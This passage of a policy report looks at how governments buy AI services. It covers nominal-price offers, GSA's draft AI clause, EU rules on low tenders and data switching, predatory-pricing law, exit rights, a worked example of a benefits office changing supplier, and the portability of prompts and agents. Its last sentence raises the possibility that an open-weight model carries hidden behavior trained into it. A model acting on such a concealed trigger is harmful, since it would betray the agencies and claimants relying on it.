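The government would own everything its staff put into a language model and everything the model produced for them. According to Alston & Bird, a law firm, the supplier would have to let agencies export this material in open or standard formats through a documented programming interface, and could not use proprietary formats that seriously hindered a move to another service. The office of benefits caseworkers described earlier could therefore take its prompts to a new supplier. Its agents would be harder to move, because the export would include their instructions but not the supplier's software for carrying them out.

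Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, describe a proposed duty for contractors to give 30 days' notice before withdrawing or replacing a model. The agency would also have access to the old and new models together for a minimum period, to compare them. Thirty days would have been much better than the few hours that HHS staff had in February 2026, although no notice period binds a president who orders agencies to stop using a product. Thirty days is also far less than the seven months the Pentagon needed. The notice duties covered changes to the service, and the main terms that law firms described did not limit renewal prices or require contractors to announce them early.

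The draft also exempted language models that were part of a common commercial product, such as a word processor. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the draft did not define a second exemption, for AI that is "incidental" to the main purchase. These exemptions could exclude AI that suppliers bundle into office software, where an agency may find it hardest to separate the AI's price from the rest.

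Suppliers objected strongly. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that more than 75 comments arrived by the August deadline. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no authority to make a government-wide rule and that a platform company cannot take responsibility for models it does not control. At GSA's listening session in July, commenters said that the notice periods were commercially impracticable and that the clause would override standard commercial licenses.

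Nvidia raised the objection that matters most for lock-in, warning that the draft would shut open-weight models out of federal contracts. The draft required contractors to pass duties down to the developers of the models they used. A developer that publishes an open-weight model may have no contract with anyone in the chain and never see government data, so nobody could make it accept those duties. Nvidia has an interest in the spread of open-weight models because it sells the chips that run them, but the problem is real. The clause was meant to make it easier for agencies to leave a supplier, but it could have removed the only kind of model they can keep running after the supplier has gone.

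*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that some of the critics welcomed the version of the clause GSA issued but still worried about how it would work. It is also unclear which offers the clause covers. GSA issued it for new contracts, but created the first one-dollar offers by modifying an existing contract. If GSA added the 2026 token discounts the same way, they may not include the clause unless GSA has also amended the underlying contracts.

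### Abnormally low tenders in the EU and the UK

The EU's main procurement directive, adopted in 2014, requires public bodies to ask bidders to explain any bid that appears abnormally low. The bidder might point to a cheaper production method, an original technical solution or unusually good terms from its own suppliers.

The public body may reject the bid only if the bidder's explanation does not account for the price. It must reject the bid if the price is low because the bidder breaks environmental, social or labor law. A separate procedure applies to a bidder whose price depends on state aid.

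The EU's Court of Justice has applied these rules to a bid of zero. Slovenia's interior ministry wanted access to a legal database, and it rejected a free offer from a company called Tax-Fin-Lex because of the price. In 2020 the court held that a price of zero did not by itself justify rejection, and that the ministry should have treated the bid as apparently abnormally low and asked for an explanation. The company had argued that it would gain a new market and a customer to cite as a reference, benefits much like those an AI supplier gets from a dollar offer. The court thought these benefits too uncertain to count as payment under a public contract, but a bidder can still mention them when explaining its price.

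The UK's Procurement Act 2023 is more permissive because it does not require a public body to question a bid that seems abnormally low. The body "may" disregard a bid it considers abnormally low, but it must first tell the supplier and let it show that it can do the work at that price. If the supplier shows this, the body must keep the bid in the competition.

Google or a well-funded AI company could easily show that it can afford to serve a ministry at a loss for a year. European rules mainly protect a public body from a supplier that will fail to deliver or that undercuts others by breaking the law. They offer less protection from a supplier that delivers well and charges more next time.

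Many cheap AI offers would also never reach this stage, because the duty to ask applies only to bids in a regulated competition. If a central purchasing body has already agreed prices with several suppliers in a framework, a ministry that orders at those prices receives no new bid to investigate. A free trial may not count as a public contract, because the buyer pays nothing. A small purchase can also fall below the value at which EU rules apply, which is €140,000 for central government in 2026. Public bodies must count options and renewals toward that value, so writing a paid second year into the trial could bring it under the rules. An official in a hurry therefore has a reason to leave out the second year, which is the part the public body most needs in writing. The EU's Data Act adds rights to switch provider but does not regulate the opening price.

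### Predatory pricing

Competition law can apply directly to a supplier, even if the agency was happy to accept its price. In the United States, under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Brooke Group*, a company that accuses a rival of predatory pricing must prove that the rival priced below an appropriate measure of its costs and had a realistic chance of recovering its losses later by charging above competitive levels. For a claim of attempted monopoly, that chance must be a "dangerous probability".

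Courts usually compare the price with the cost of serving additional customers, and the dollar offers would usually be below that cost. Anyone bringing a case would have difficulty showing that the company could later recover its losses. At least five AI companies offered agencies a nominal price in 2025, so if OpenAI raised its price, an agency could try Claude, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity. OpenAI would have to drive most of its competitors out of the market, and keep them out, before it could raise prices for everyone, and Google and Microsoft in particular can outlast a price war.

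It would also have been hard for the suppliers to carry out a predatory pricing scheme together. In *Matsushita* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Japanese television makers had jointly sold below cost for years in order to charge more later. Each company in such a scheme must take losses now for a later gain that depends on all the others keeping to the plan.

The two-period pricing model suggests that a supplier might recover its loss from the agencies it has locked in, even while it competes fiercely for new ones. With 4,000 active users, the $432,000 loss comes to $108 per user, well below the $265 a year that, in the middle case, an agency planning three years ahead might pay to avoid switching. The Supreme Court accepted a related idea in 1992, when it allowed a case against Kodak to proceed because owners of its copiers might be unable to avoid higher repair prices. But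 Kodak was not a predatory-pricing case, and lower courts have mostly limited that ruling to sellers that changed their policy after customers had committed, whereas agencies knew from the start that the dollar price was temporary.

EU law requires less proof but applies to fewer companies. It presumes that a dominant company is abusing its position if it charges less than its average variable cost (the costs that rise with output, divided by the number of units). If the price is above that level but below average total cost, a regulator must show that the company meant to eliminate a competitor. The regulator does not have to prove that the company could recover its losses.

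Whether a discounted AI service is priced below cost depends heavily on which costs are counted. At Anthropic's average margin, its tokens would sell for well above variable cost even at 40% off. But the company's total computing bill, including research, was about 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, before salaries. The same discount could therefore put the price below total cost, and a case against a dominant company would then depend on its intentions.

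But no supplier of chat services to governments is clearly dominant, so this test may never apply to the dollar offers. Microsoft is the most plausible exception because of its strength in office software, and a complaint about Copilot would probably concern bundling as much as price. A case would also come too late for the first renewals. The European Commission did not fine the chipmaker Qualcomm until 2019 for selling below cost between 2009 and 2011 to push out a smaller rival, Icera.

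### Which rules bind

| Rule | Force | Effect on a dollar AI offer |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on voluntary services | Binding | None, if there is a price or a written waiver |
| FAR on buying-in | Part duty, part advice | The duty rarely reaches commercial renewals; the advice is to get later prices first |
| US price reasonableness | Binding | Catches high prices only |
| US limits on sole-source awards | Binding | Agency must compete the renewal or justify not doing so |
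| OMB M-25-22 | Binding on agencies | Agency must address lock-in, but no limit on price |
| GSA AI clause | Binding where a contract includes it | Data and notice in the June draft, but no limit on price |
| EU rule on abnormally low tenders | Binding in regulated competitions | Buyer must ask for an explanation |
| UK rule on abnormally low tenders | Optional for the buyer | Buyer may ask, then reject |
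| Predatory-pricing law | Binding on companies with market power | Hard to apply while several rivals compete |

No rule in the table requires a supplier offering a service for a dollar to state what it will charge the following year. For US agencies, the strongest protection is the duty to open the renewal to competition, and its value depends on how early they start. An agency that starts collecting offers six months before the low price expires can use them to bargain, but one that starts in the last two weeks may have to choose between a weak sole-source justification and a gap in service.

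## The right to leave and the time to do it

An agency that finds a better AI supplier still needs the old service until the new one works, which can take months. Exit rights let a buyer leave, take its data and keep the service running during the move. Customers in the European Union have several of these rights by law. American agencies mostly depend on their contracts for them, though the White House memorandum M-25-22 and GSA's AI clause provide some support.

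### What each right prevents

The right to end a contract without penalty keeps an agency from paying for a service it no longer wants, whether because of price or for another reason. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) describes a $47 million contract that Michigan's unemployment agency signed in 2013 for a system with automated fraud detection. By 2015 the system had wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, but the state did not replace it until 2022. Weak exit terms may not have caused the delay. But in the data the paper uses on state AI contracts, the average contract ran for seven years, which gives a state few natural chances to leave.

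Export rights keep agencies from losing their work, as HHS staff feared they would when they had only a few hours to save their Claude projects. A useful export includes prompts, uploaded documents, logs, and each agent's instructions, tools and permissions. Another program must be able to read the files, because a PDF of every chat might satisfy the records office but would hardly help anyone rebuild an agent. The agency also needs the logs to explain old decisions, since a claimant may appeal months after the supplier has gone. Kim and Kesari report that Arkansas could not explain the details of a model it used to determine Medicaid benefits.

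Continued service at the old price while an agency switches suppliers prevents a gap in service and keeps the old supplier from exploiting the agency's fear of one. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch roads and waterways agency, had to go to court to keep its VMware support while it moved off the software. A contract can set the length and price of this transition period in advance.

Help with the transfer saves the agency's staff from working out by trial and error how the old product stored its data and connected to other systems. Deletion keeps a former supplier from holding claimants' medical and financial details after the agency stops monitoring it. The agency should check its export before the supplier deletes anything, or it could lose official records.

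An agency can also lose a model without changing supplier. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from most versions of ChatGPT the same day, then restored GPT-4o to paying users after they complained. An agency with prompts tuned to an older model would have had to retest them immediately. Notice before a model is withdrawn gives an agency time to retest, especially if it can use both versions during the notice period. In 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice in its developer documentation. An agency should also ask for notice of substantial changes, since a supplier can update a model without changing its name.

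### The EU's switching rules

The European Union's Data Act has given customers of "data processing services" the right to switch providers since 12 September 2025. The term covers cloud infrastructure, platforms and software used over a network. The rules protect public bodies as well as companies and apply to American suppliers with customers in the EU.

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Notice before the move | The supplier can require two months at most |
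| The move itself | 30 days, or up to seven months if the supplier shows that 30 is technically unfeasible |
| Retrieving any remaining data | At least 30 days after the move |
| Deletion | After the retrieval period, if the switch succeeded |

An ordinary switch therefore takes up to about four months, and a supplier can extend it to about ten at most. A supplier that needs more than 30 days for the move must explain why within 14 working days of the request. The customer can also extend the move once, for as long as it considers appropriate. The contract stays in force throughout the move, and the supplier must keep the service running, give reasonable help and warn the customer of known risks to continuity.

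Until 12 January 2027, a supplier can charge for switching, but no more than its direct costs. After that date, it cannot charge for switching. The ban does not cover the ordinary price of the service or a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU Data Act lets a customer end a fixed-term contract early. DLA Piper (2025) reads the Act as letting customers end any contract it covers, including older ones with a minimum term, but says suppliers can charge an early termination penalty if they disclosed it before the customer signed. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* treats the question as unsettled, because the Act might only entitle the customer to move its data. If a ministry leaves a three-year contract worth €1 million a year after the first year, €2 million of its commitment remains. The Act does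 not set the penalty for leaving, so the ministry should agree on one before it signs.

The continued service also has no guaranteed price. The existing contract applies during the move, including any clause that ends a promotional price or lets the supplier raise its rates, so a ministry with every right in the Act could still pay three times as much while it leaves.

### How well the rules fit AI

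The Act's rules were written with cloud computing in mind. It is unclear whether they cover "AI as a Service", according to Technology's Legal Edge's *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (2025). They probably cover a hosted chat product, which is much like other online software, but it is less certain that they cover access to a model through a programming interface. Greenberg Traurig adds that the status of resellers and many software services depends on how courts read the definition, which matters for public bodies that buy AI through a reseller.

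If the rules apply, an office could take its prompts, documents and chat history with it when it leaves. Taylor Wessing describes the portable material as essentially what the customer has uploaded, but the Act's definition of exportable data also includes output and metadata generated by the customer's use. The supplier does not have to hand over anything protected by its own intellectual property or trade secrets, so it can keep the model. It is less clear who keeps a model that the supplier has adjusted using the office's files, because both sides contributed to it, so the contract should specify this.

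The Act also requires less of AI suppliers than of companies that rent out basic computing infrastructure. An infrastructure provider must take reasonable steps to help the customer reach "functional equivalence", meaning the new service does the same job. A software provider must offer open interfaces and, where no common standard exists, export the data in a machine-readable format. A ministry could therefore receive a complete description of its agents but be unable to run any of them on the new service.

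A customer that started on a free tier can still take its data with it when it leaves. But the switching rules do not cover a version that a supplier provides for a limited time for testing and evaluation and not for production use. A ministry that uses a free pilot to decide real claims could face a dispute over whether the pilot is such a test version, so it should have the supplier confirm in writing that the switching rules apply. The supplier must in any case tell customers before they sign if some of the rules won't apply.

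### The amendments of 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A negotiating draft from June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would exempt contracts signed by 12 September 2025 from most of the switching rules if the supplier has largely adapted the service to a single customer or is a smaller company. Neither exemption would cover basic infrastructure, and the limits on switching charges would still apply to exempt contracts.

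Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reports that draft opinions from two European Parliament committees would delete both exemptions. The committees fear that suppliers would relabel standard products as custom-made to keep customers locked in. The exemptions matter less for AI than they might seem to, because ministries have signed many of their AI contracts since the cutoff date.

The June draft would also let suppliers charge "proportionate" penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early, as long as the penalties do not obstruct switching. The provision would apply to new contracts as well, so it could affect AI buyers more than the exemptions would.

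The member states agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can't begin until Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Industry groups do not expect Parliament to have one before early 2027, so the ban on switching charges should take effect on schedule.

### What buyers ask for and what suppliers offer

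The Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement* recommends a short first term, a termination clause of 60 to 90 days, public ownership of data and custom code, and support during the transition. It also suggests asking any supplier of a free pilot what it usually charges. The guide is a checklist, so a lawyer would still have to write the clauses.

The EU's model AI clauses for public buyers, updated in March 2025, come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They deal mainly with documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and rights over data. These terms help an agency explain its past decisions after it leaves a service. A buyer attaches the clauses to an ordinary contract, which still has to cover payment, delivery and termination.

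| Right | Open Contracting Partnership | EU Data Act | GSA's June 2026 draft clause | Token discounts announced through GSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract | 60 to 90 days | Two months' notice, perhaps with a penalty | Left to the main contract | No minimum purchase, so an agency can stop using the service |
| Export | Full data access | Machine-readable export | Inputs and outputs in open formats | Not among the announced terms |
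| Service during the move | Transition support | 30 days, which the customer can extend | Overlap when a supplier replaces a model | Not among the announced terms |
| Old price during the move | Not covered | Only if the contract provides it | Not covered | Until the discount ends |
| Notice of model withdrawal | Not covered | Not covered | 30 days | Not among the announced terms |

An agency can easily stop buying tokens under the 2026 discounts, but the announced terms don't give it the right to keep the service for a few months after the discounts end. Neither did the original Claude offer. Suppliers' larger private contracts may have better terms, but may also be harder to leave if they include a minimum spend.

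Many buyers never ask for better terms because they don't know about them. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency built its AI guidance, including model clauses, into the online marketplace where agencies buy technology, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*. Officials see the guidance while choosing a product, when it can still affect the contract.

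### Ranking functions by how long they can stop

No contract can guarantee uninterrupted service. Even generous exit terms would not have helped when the president ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Each agency therefore needs to know how long it can manage without its AI tools, a limit that continuity planners call the maximum tolerable downtime. Agencies should set this limit for each task, because an office may use AI both to flag urgent cases and to tidy up meeting notes, and it can manage longer without the second.

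For work that arrives steadily, a simple calculation gives the limit:

weeks until serious harm = largest acceptable backlog ÷ (cases arriving per week − cases staff can decide per week without AI)

If 1,000 claims arrive each week and staff can decide only 800 without AI, the backlog grows by 200 a week. An office that can tolerate 1,000 extra claims waiting reaches its limit in five weeks. The people who run the program should set that limit, since they know when a late payment would make someone lose their home.

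| How long the task can stop | Example | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes or hours | Translating emergency calls | Interpreters on call, and a second AI service already connected |
| A few days | Flagging claimants with no money for food or rent | Fixed rules that search the application form, and staff who check the results |
| A few weeks | Finding missing documents in ordinary claims | A second supplier with security approval, and a paper checklist until it is ready |
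| Months | Summarizing research for policy papers | Wait, and hold a new competition |

A second supplier is little help if every supplier raises its price or the agency's AI budget runs out. The agency then needs a simpler tool or people who can do the work. An office with urgent work should therefore have its staff practice without AI and measure how many cases they complete.

A backup AI service is cheap to keep when the provider charges by the token and requires no minimum purchase. The agency pays no token charges while the service is unused, but it still has to pay for security approval and occasional tests.

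### A claims office changes supplier

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week. It used to employ 50 caseworkers, who each decided 20 claims a week. Six AI agents now check applications for missing documents, summarize medical evidence and draft letters. With this help, each caseworker decides 25 claims a week, so the office now employs 40.

On 1 March 2027 the supplier announces that its price will triple on 22 March. Three weeks is about as much notice as OpenAI's new terms gave agencies in 2026. The office has no money for the increase, but its second supplier already has security approval. Rebuilding the agents takes 600 hours, or ten weeks for two specialists who can each spend 30 hours a week on it. Four caseworkers then spend four weeks checking the new agents' work. After the switch on 5 July, everyone works slightly more slowly for another four weeks, deciding 23 claims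 each.

The outcome depends on whether the contract lets the office keep the old service at the old price for 180 days after it gives notice. The table compares the two cases. The backlog is the number of extra claims waiting at the end of each period.

| Dates in 2027 | Work on the move | Decisions per week, with the right | Backlog | Decisions per week, without it | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
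| 1 to 21 March | Comparing offers; notice on 15 March | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 22 March to 6 June | Export, then rebuilding agents | 1,000 | 0 | 800 | 2,200 |
| 7 June to 4 July | Testing by four caseworkers | 900 | 400 | 720 | 3,320 |
| 5 July to 1 August | Learning the new service | 920 | 720 | 920 | 3,640 |

With the right to leave, a new claimant in August waits about five days longer than usual. Without it, the extra wait is about 25 days. If overtime lets the office decide 100 more claims a week, it clears the backlog in late September with the right and in April 2028 without it. To prevent the larger backlog, the office would have needed ten more trained caseworkers on 22 March, which is the number of posts it had cut.

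These figures assume that every caseworker can still decide 20 claims a week without AI. If half of them learned the job with AI and can decide only 16 without it, the backlog reaches about 4,800.

In the better case, the old contract could run until 11 September, almost ten weeks after the switch, which leaves room for delays. The office checks its export while it still has both services. The old supplier keeps the data for 30 days after the switch, then deletes it in August and confirms the deletion in writing.

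The Data Act's standard timetable would be too short for this office. If it gave notice on 15 March, the move would begin by 15 May and end by 14 June, three weeks before the new service was ready. The office would have to use its right to extend the timetable, and could still face the tripled price from 22 March.

The office without the right might do better to pay the higher price. Suppose each claim needs three agent tasks at $1.26 each, the discounted price from the earlier example. The AI bill is $3,780 a week, and paying triple for the 15 weeks from 22 March to 4 July would cost an extra $113,400. Going without AI would leave 2,920 more claims waiting than in the better case. At 1.6 hours per claim and $75 an hour, clearing them would cost about $350,000, and the delay would also harm claimants. A supplier that knew this could charge about six times the old price before the office would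 save money by stopping.

### Whether exit rights cost more than they are worth

Suppliers have good reason to charge for some exit rights. AI companies may reserve computing capacity more than a year ahead, so a customer that can leave at any time is riskier than one with a fixed commitment. Smaller cloud companies may also need fixed contracts to plan their finances and attract investment, according to the Council's draft.

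The two-period pricing model supports part of this objection. In the earlier example, a switching cost of $150 led to a first-year price of $65 and a second-year price of $350. If exit rights cut the switching cost to $50, the first-year price rises to $155 and the second-year price falls to $250. The buyer pays $380 in today's money either way. An official who looks only at the first year will conclude that exit rights more than doubled the price.

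Exit rights can save money overall when the opening price is already near zero, because the supplier can't lower it further to offset a high renewal price. US toll-free telephone prices fell after businesses gained the right to keep their numbers when they switched carriers.

There is less evidence on whether such rights drive suppliers away. Google announced two days before the Data Act's rules took effect that it would drop some of its data transfer charges (Techzine, *EU Data Act in force as of today*, 2025). Large suppliers may accept terms for the whole European market that they would refuse a single city. A small agency is therefore more likely to get exit rights through a joint contract, although a weak clause there affects every member. In the data Kim and Kesari used, more than four-fifths of state AI contracts came through one cooperative program.

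An agency can estimate what a right is worth before agreeing to pay for it. The claims office would have saved $113,400 with its right to the old price. If it expects to need that right in one year out of five, the right is worth about $22,700 a year, or 11.5% of its annual AI bill of $196,560. Deletion and export in a usable format should cost the supplier much less, so the office has less reason to accept a higher price for them.

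Supporters of exit rights argue that even unused rights save customers money, because a supplier charges less when its customer can leave. This is true only if the supplier believes the customer might leave. Fewer than 1% of UK cloud customers switch each year, and HHS sought to continue its Claude service without competition even though its staff already had ChatGPT. The claims office could make its threat to leave more believable by moving one of its six agents to the second supplier every year and recording how many hours each move takes.

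## Making AI services replaceable

The number of hours needed to move an agent to another supplier depends mostly on how the office built it. In the benefits office, the agent that looks for missing documents has six layers. Caseworkers start it from a user interface. It works on stored data, such as claimants' files and the office manual. A prompt holds its instructions, and connectors let it open the case system. A model does the reading and writing, and a host runs that model on its computers. An office that kept these layers separate can change the model or the host without replacing the rest, whereas one that bought all six as a single product has to replace them together.

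### The layers and their standards

| Layer | What makes it replaceable | How well that works in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | A screen the agency controls, with any model behind it | Well for chat, less well for extras such as stored projects |
| Stored data | Original files in open formats, outside the AI service | Well, though the search index needs rebuilding |
| Prompts | Text files in the agency's own system | They copy perfectly but may work worse |
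| Tools and connectors | The Model Context Protocol | The connection moves, but permissions and testing start again |
| Model | A common programming interface | Well for simple requests, less well for agents |
| Hosting | A model that several companies run | Well for open-weight models, partly for others |

The search index needs rebuilding because many applications find documents by turning each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Different embedding models produce different numbers, so a new model has to process every document. This is a small job if the office still has the originals.

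Chat Completions, a format that OpenAI designed and many competitors accept, is the nearest thing to a common standard for calling a model. The application sends a list of messages and the name of a model, and gets back a reply in a fixed structure. Baseten, a company that hosts open-weight models, says in its documentation, *Chat Completions*, that switching from OpenAI requires changing only the web address and the access key.

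Agents usually need more than this format covers. Oracle's *OCI OpenAI-Compatible Endpoints* recommends a newer OpenAI format, the Responses API, for agents on Oracle's cloud. Agents there can also use memory, file storage and other tools. An agent that relies on these tools is harder to move to another provider than one that only sends messages.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024 and other large AI companies then adopted, is a common format for connecting tools. The office writes a small program, an MCP server, for its case system. The server gives any compatible AI application a list of possible actions, such as opening a file, and the information each one requires. The model picks an action, the application sends the request, and the server returns the result. An office with six internal systems and three AI services needs six MCP servers, instead of the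 18 connectors it might need without a standard.

The office still has to decide which files the new service may open, and a new model may pick the wrong action from the same list. Support for the protocol also varies. Purdue University's AI gateway, run by its computing center RCAC, accepts ordinary requests in OpenAI's format but uses additional fields for MCP tools. Code that fills in those fields would need changes to work with another service.

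Standards only help if programmers use them. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined code changes on GitHub that followed the retirement of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. In 94% of cases, programmers had written the model's name into the program itself instead of a settings file. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the old model had shut down, although only about 40% of those late changes were clearly repairs to a working product. Of the changes that named a new model, 8% switched to another supplier.

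The median change added 6 lines of code for applications that only sent prompts, 63 for those with agents or tools, 155 for those that searched documents, and 693 for those with a fine-tuned model (one that someone had trained further on their own data). These are public projects, and an agency with its own IT staff may plan better, but the pattern matches the earlier cost estimates for moving agents.

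Kim also concludes that an abstraction layer, which is code that lets one application call several suppliers, makes the fix smaller but doesn't make it happen earlier. The data don't clearly support the claim about size. Applications that already had a layer added a median of 20 lines, while those without one added 8, perhaps because the applications with a layer were larger. The finding on timing is clearer, since 70% of projects with a layer and 72% of those without one made the change late.

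### USAi as a working gateway

A gateway is an abstraction layer that another organization runs. It takes requests in one format and passes them to whichever model the customer names. GSA's version, USAi, has a chat assistant, a console for tracking use and a programming interface. USAi's *API Documentation* listed 27 language models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in November 2026. An office can send the same claim to Claude and to GPT by changing one field. USAi advertised this as a way to choose models "without being locked into a single provider's platform".

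Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, argues that USAi's value starts with the time it saves agencies. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), he says GSA takes on the "boring" work of buying and testing, which can take an agency months. That is probably true for chat and experiments. But according to USAi, an access key does not authorize an agency to launch an application built on the programming interface, so the agency still has to do some of the security work.

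USAi was itself free when GSA launched it in August 2025. *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reported that 15 agencies were using it by April 2026, that others were on a waiting list, and that GSA planned to start charging in the budget year that began in October. In June, more than 25 agencies were using it, and GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year (MeriTalk, 2026). At the start of September, GSA's website listed the price as a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs".

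GSA does not appear to have published the fee. It tells agencies that USAi's free trial has ended and that rates are still being set. In May, GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said his office was still working out a cost model with agencies (Dille, 2026). Agencies that built on USAi to protect themselves from suppliers' price changes therefore adopted it without knowing what it would cost.

GSA aims only to recover its costs, which limits how far the fee can rise. But each agency's share depends on how many others stay. If the platform cost $10 million a year to run, 85 agencies would pay about $118,000 each, while 25 would pay $400,000 each.

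A gateway also limits what its customers can do. USAi does not yet support structured output, which makes a model reply in a fixed data format and which an agent may need when it sends data to a case system. USAi also limits each access key to three chat requests a second. The claims office runs 3,000 agent tasks a week at 35 steps each, or 105,000 requests, which one key could handle in just under ten hours. A much larger office would need several keys or another way to reach the models.

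GSA can also remove a model from the platform, as it did with Claude within hours of the president's order in 2026. Because USAi follows OpenAI's format, an agency can fairly easily switch its software from USAi to a supplier, but it can do so quickly only if it already has a contract and security approval for that supplier.

IONOS, a commercial cloud host in Germany, accepts the same kind of request, and a public body could use it much as it would a government gateway. IONOS's *OpenAI Compatible Endpoints* includes an option for setting the format of the reply, which USAi lacks. An application that uses this option on IONOS would fail on USAi, although both follow the same standard.

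### Moving prompts and agents to another model

A prompt written for one model usually runs on another, but the results are hard to predict. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tuned prompts on one model and reused them unchanged on others. Average scores on 559 chess puzzles rose in 31 of 49 pairings and fell in 16. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), reusing a tuned prompt lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average when models judged whether one statement follows from another.

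In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the loss from reusing a prompt on a new model "common and severe". They compare the reused prompt with one tuned for the new model, whereas the chess and inference experiments compare it with the new model's ordinary performance. A reused prompt can work better than no tuning and still be clearly worse than a prompt made for the new model.

Instructions about output format cause much of the trouble in moving prompts between models. Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, had models extract details such as size and color from online product listings, using 128,000 examples. The task description carried over reliably, but the output rules needed adapting. For Amazon's Nova Pro, adapting the prompt raised the F1 score, which penalizes both wrong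 and missing answers, from 74.8% to 76.3%. Across the study, automatic adaptation matched experts' prompts with 97% less manual work.

Verint, which sells customer-service software, was in a position closer to what an agency would face when it had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers questions in 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team tested 11 candidates with the old prompt. They rejected both of OpenAI's open-weight models, which could not reliably produce the required format. Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, had a similar problem until the team added examples to the prompt.

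On Verint's own questions, Qwen3-32B then answered correctly about 10 percentage points more often than the old model, Claude 3 Haiku (90% interval 4 to 16), while Amazon's Nova Micro did so about 9 points less often. Verint chose Qwen for most of the work, at a lower price. Claude 3 Haiku was a small model from early 2024, so it was easier to replace than a current model would be.

Agents' instructions seem to transfer fairly well between models. Developers often store them as skills, which are folders of guidance and scripts that a model loads when it needs them. In *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) swapped skills between two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on six benchmarks, including spreadsheets and business workflows. The swapped skills improved 11 of 12 results, by 4.2 points on average. Skills that a model had developed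 itself added 7.6 points across the whole study, so roughly half the benefit transferred.

Other experiments had similar results. In *SkillCraft* (2026), four models all completed eight hard tasks using skills that Claude had written. In *SkillAdam* (2026), skills tuned on GPT-5.5 kept 76% to 81% of their score when used with GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model that would probably have scored lower anyway.

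The program that runs the agent can affect performance more than added skills do. Without any added skills, GLM-5.2 scored 20.8% on business workflows in Anthropic's Claude Code and 42.2% in OpenAI's Codex. On difficult search questions, it scored 45.9% in Claude Code and 22.6% in Codex. An agency that keeps its model but changes the program could therefore see its results improve or worsen substantially.

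A new model can also pick up the old one's habits. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a larger Qwen model that took over a smaller one's work history showed fewer signs of checking its work, almost as few as the smaller model. The experiment does not prove that the reduced checking caused the changes in performance. Still, an office might do better to pass on the facts of each case without the old model's working notes.

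### Why an agency needs its own tests

A new model with a higher average score may not be better at an agency's own work. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, yet GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions, meaning that its success rate on each of them was at least 20 points lower. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average fell by 3.9 points, almost entirely because the replies broke exact formatting rules. A caseworker might not notice such an error, but it could cause a case system to reject the file.

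Toloka's *GPT 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* reports a sharper conflict between public tests and business tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public tests of agents but scored about 4 points lower on 711 business tasks. In two-thirds of the cases where GPT-5.5 reliably succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol reliably failed, the cause was an unnecessary action or a wrong value. Toloka sells AI evaluation, so it benefits if customers distrust public tests. But its result is plausible, and in a benefits office an unnecessary action could be a letter that needlessly frightens a claimant.

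The claims office can build a test set from past claims whose correct outcomes experienced caseworkers have confirmed. It should score urgent and unusual claims separately, because a model can fail on them and still have a good overall score. If a model handles 90% of claims correctly, a test on 200 claims gives a result within about 4 points of the true rate, and a test on about 860 gives one within 2 points. Confirming the outcomes of 860 claims, at 15 minutes each and $75 an hour, costs about $16,000, and the office can reuse the set for every later model.

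Tests also save time. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the first model change at the company Tursio took a couple of months. With a fixed set of tests and a prompting guide, the process took a couple of weeks, though some of the improvement may have come from practice.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

An agency can keep using an open-weight model after any one supplier's contract ends. The model also offers some protection if every commercial supplier raises its price at once, because hosting companies can compete to run it for the agency.

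The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. That may be acceptable for a fallback, since a model less than a year behind should be about as good as the one the agency used a year earlier. At Verint, the gap on simple questions was small. Qwen3-32B improved on the old model by about 3 points less than Claude 4.5 Haiku did on the company's own questions and 2 points less on a public test, well within the margin of error. Long agent tasks are harder, and an agency would have to test those itself.

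Where a model comes from is a more awkward problem for US agencies, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Several agencies and states barred DeepSeek's app from government devices in 2025. Running a Chinese model on American servers keeps the data out of China, but it doesn't rule out hidden behavior trained into the model, and an agency's security staff may still refuse to use it.

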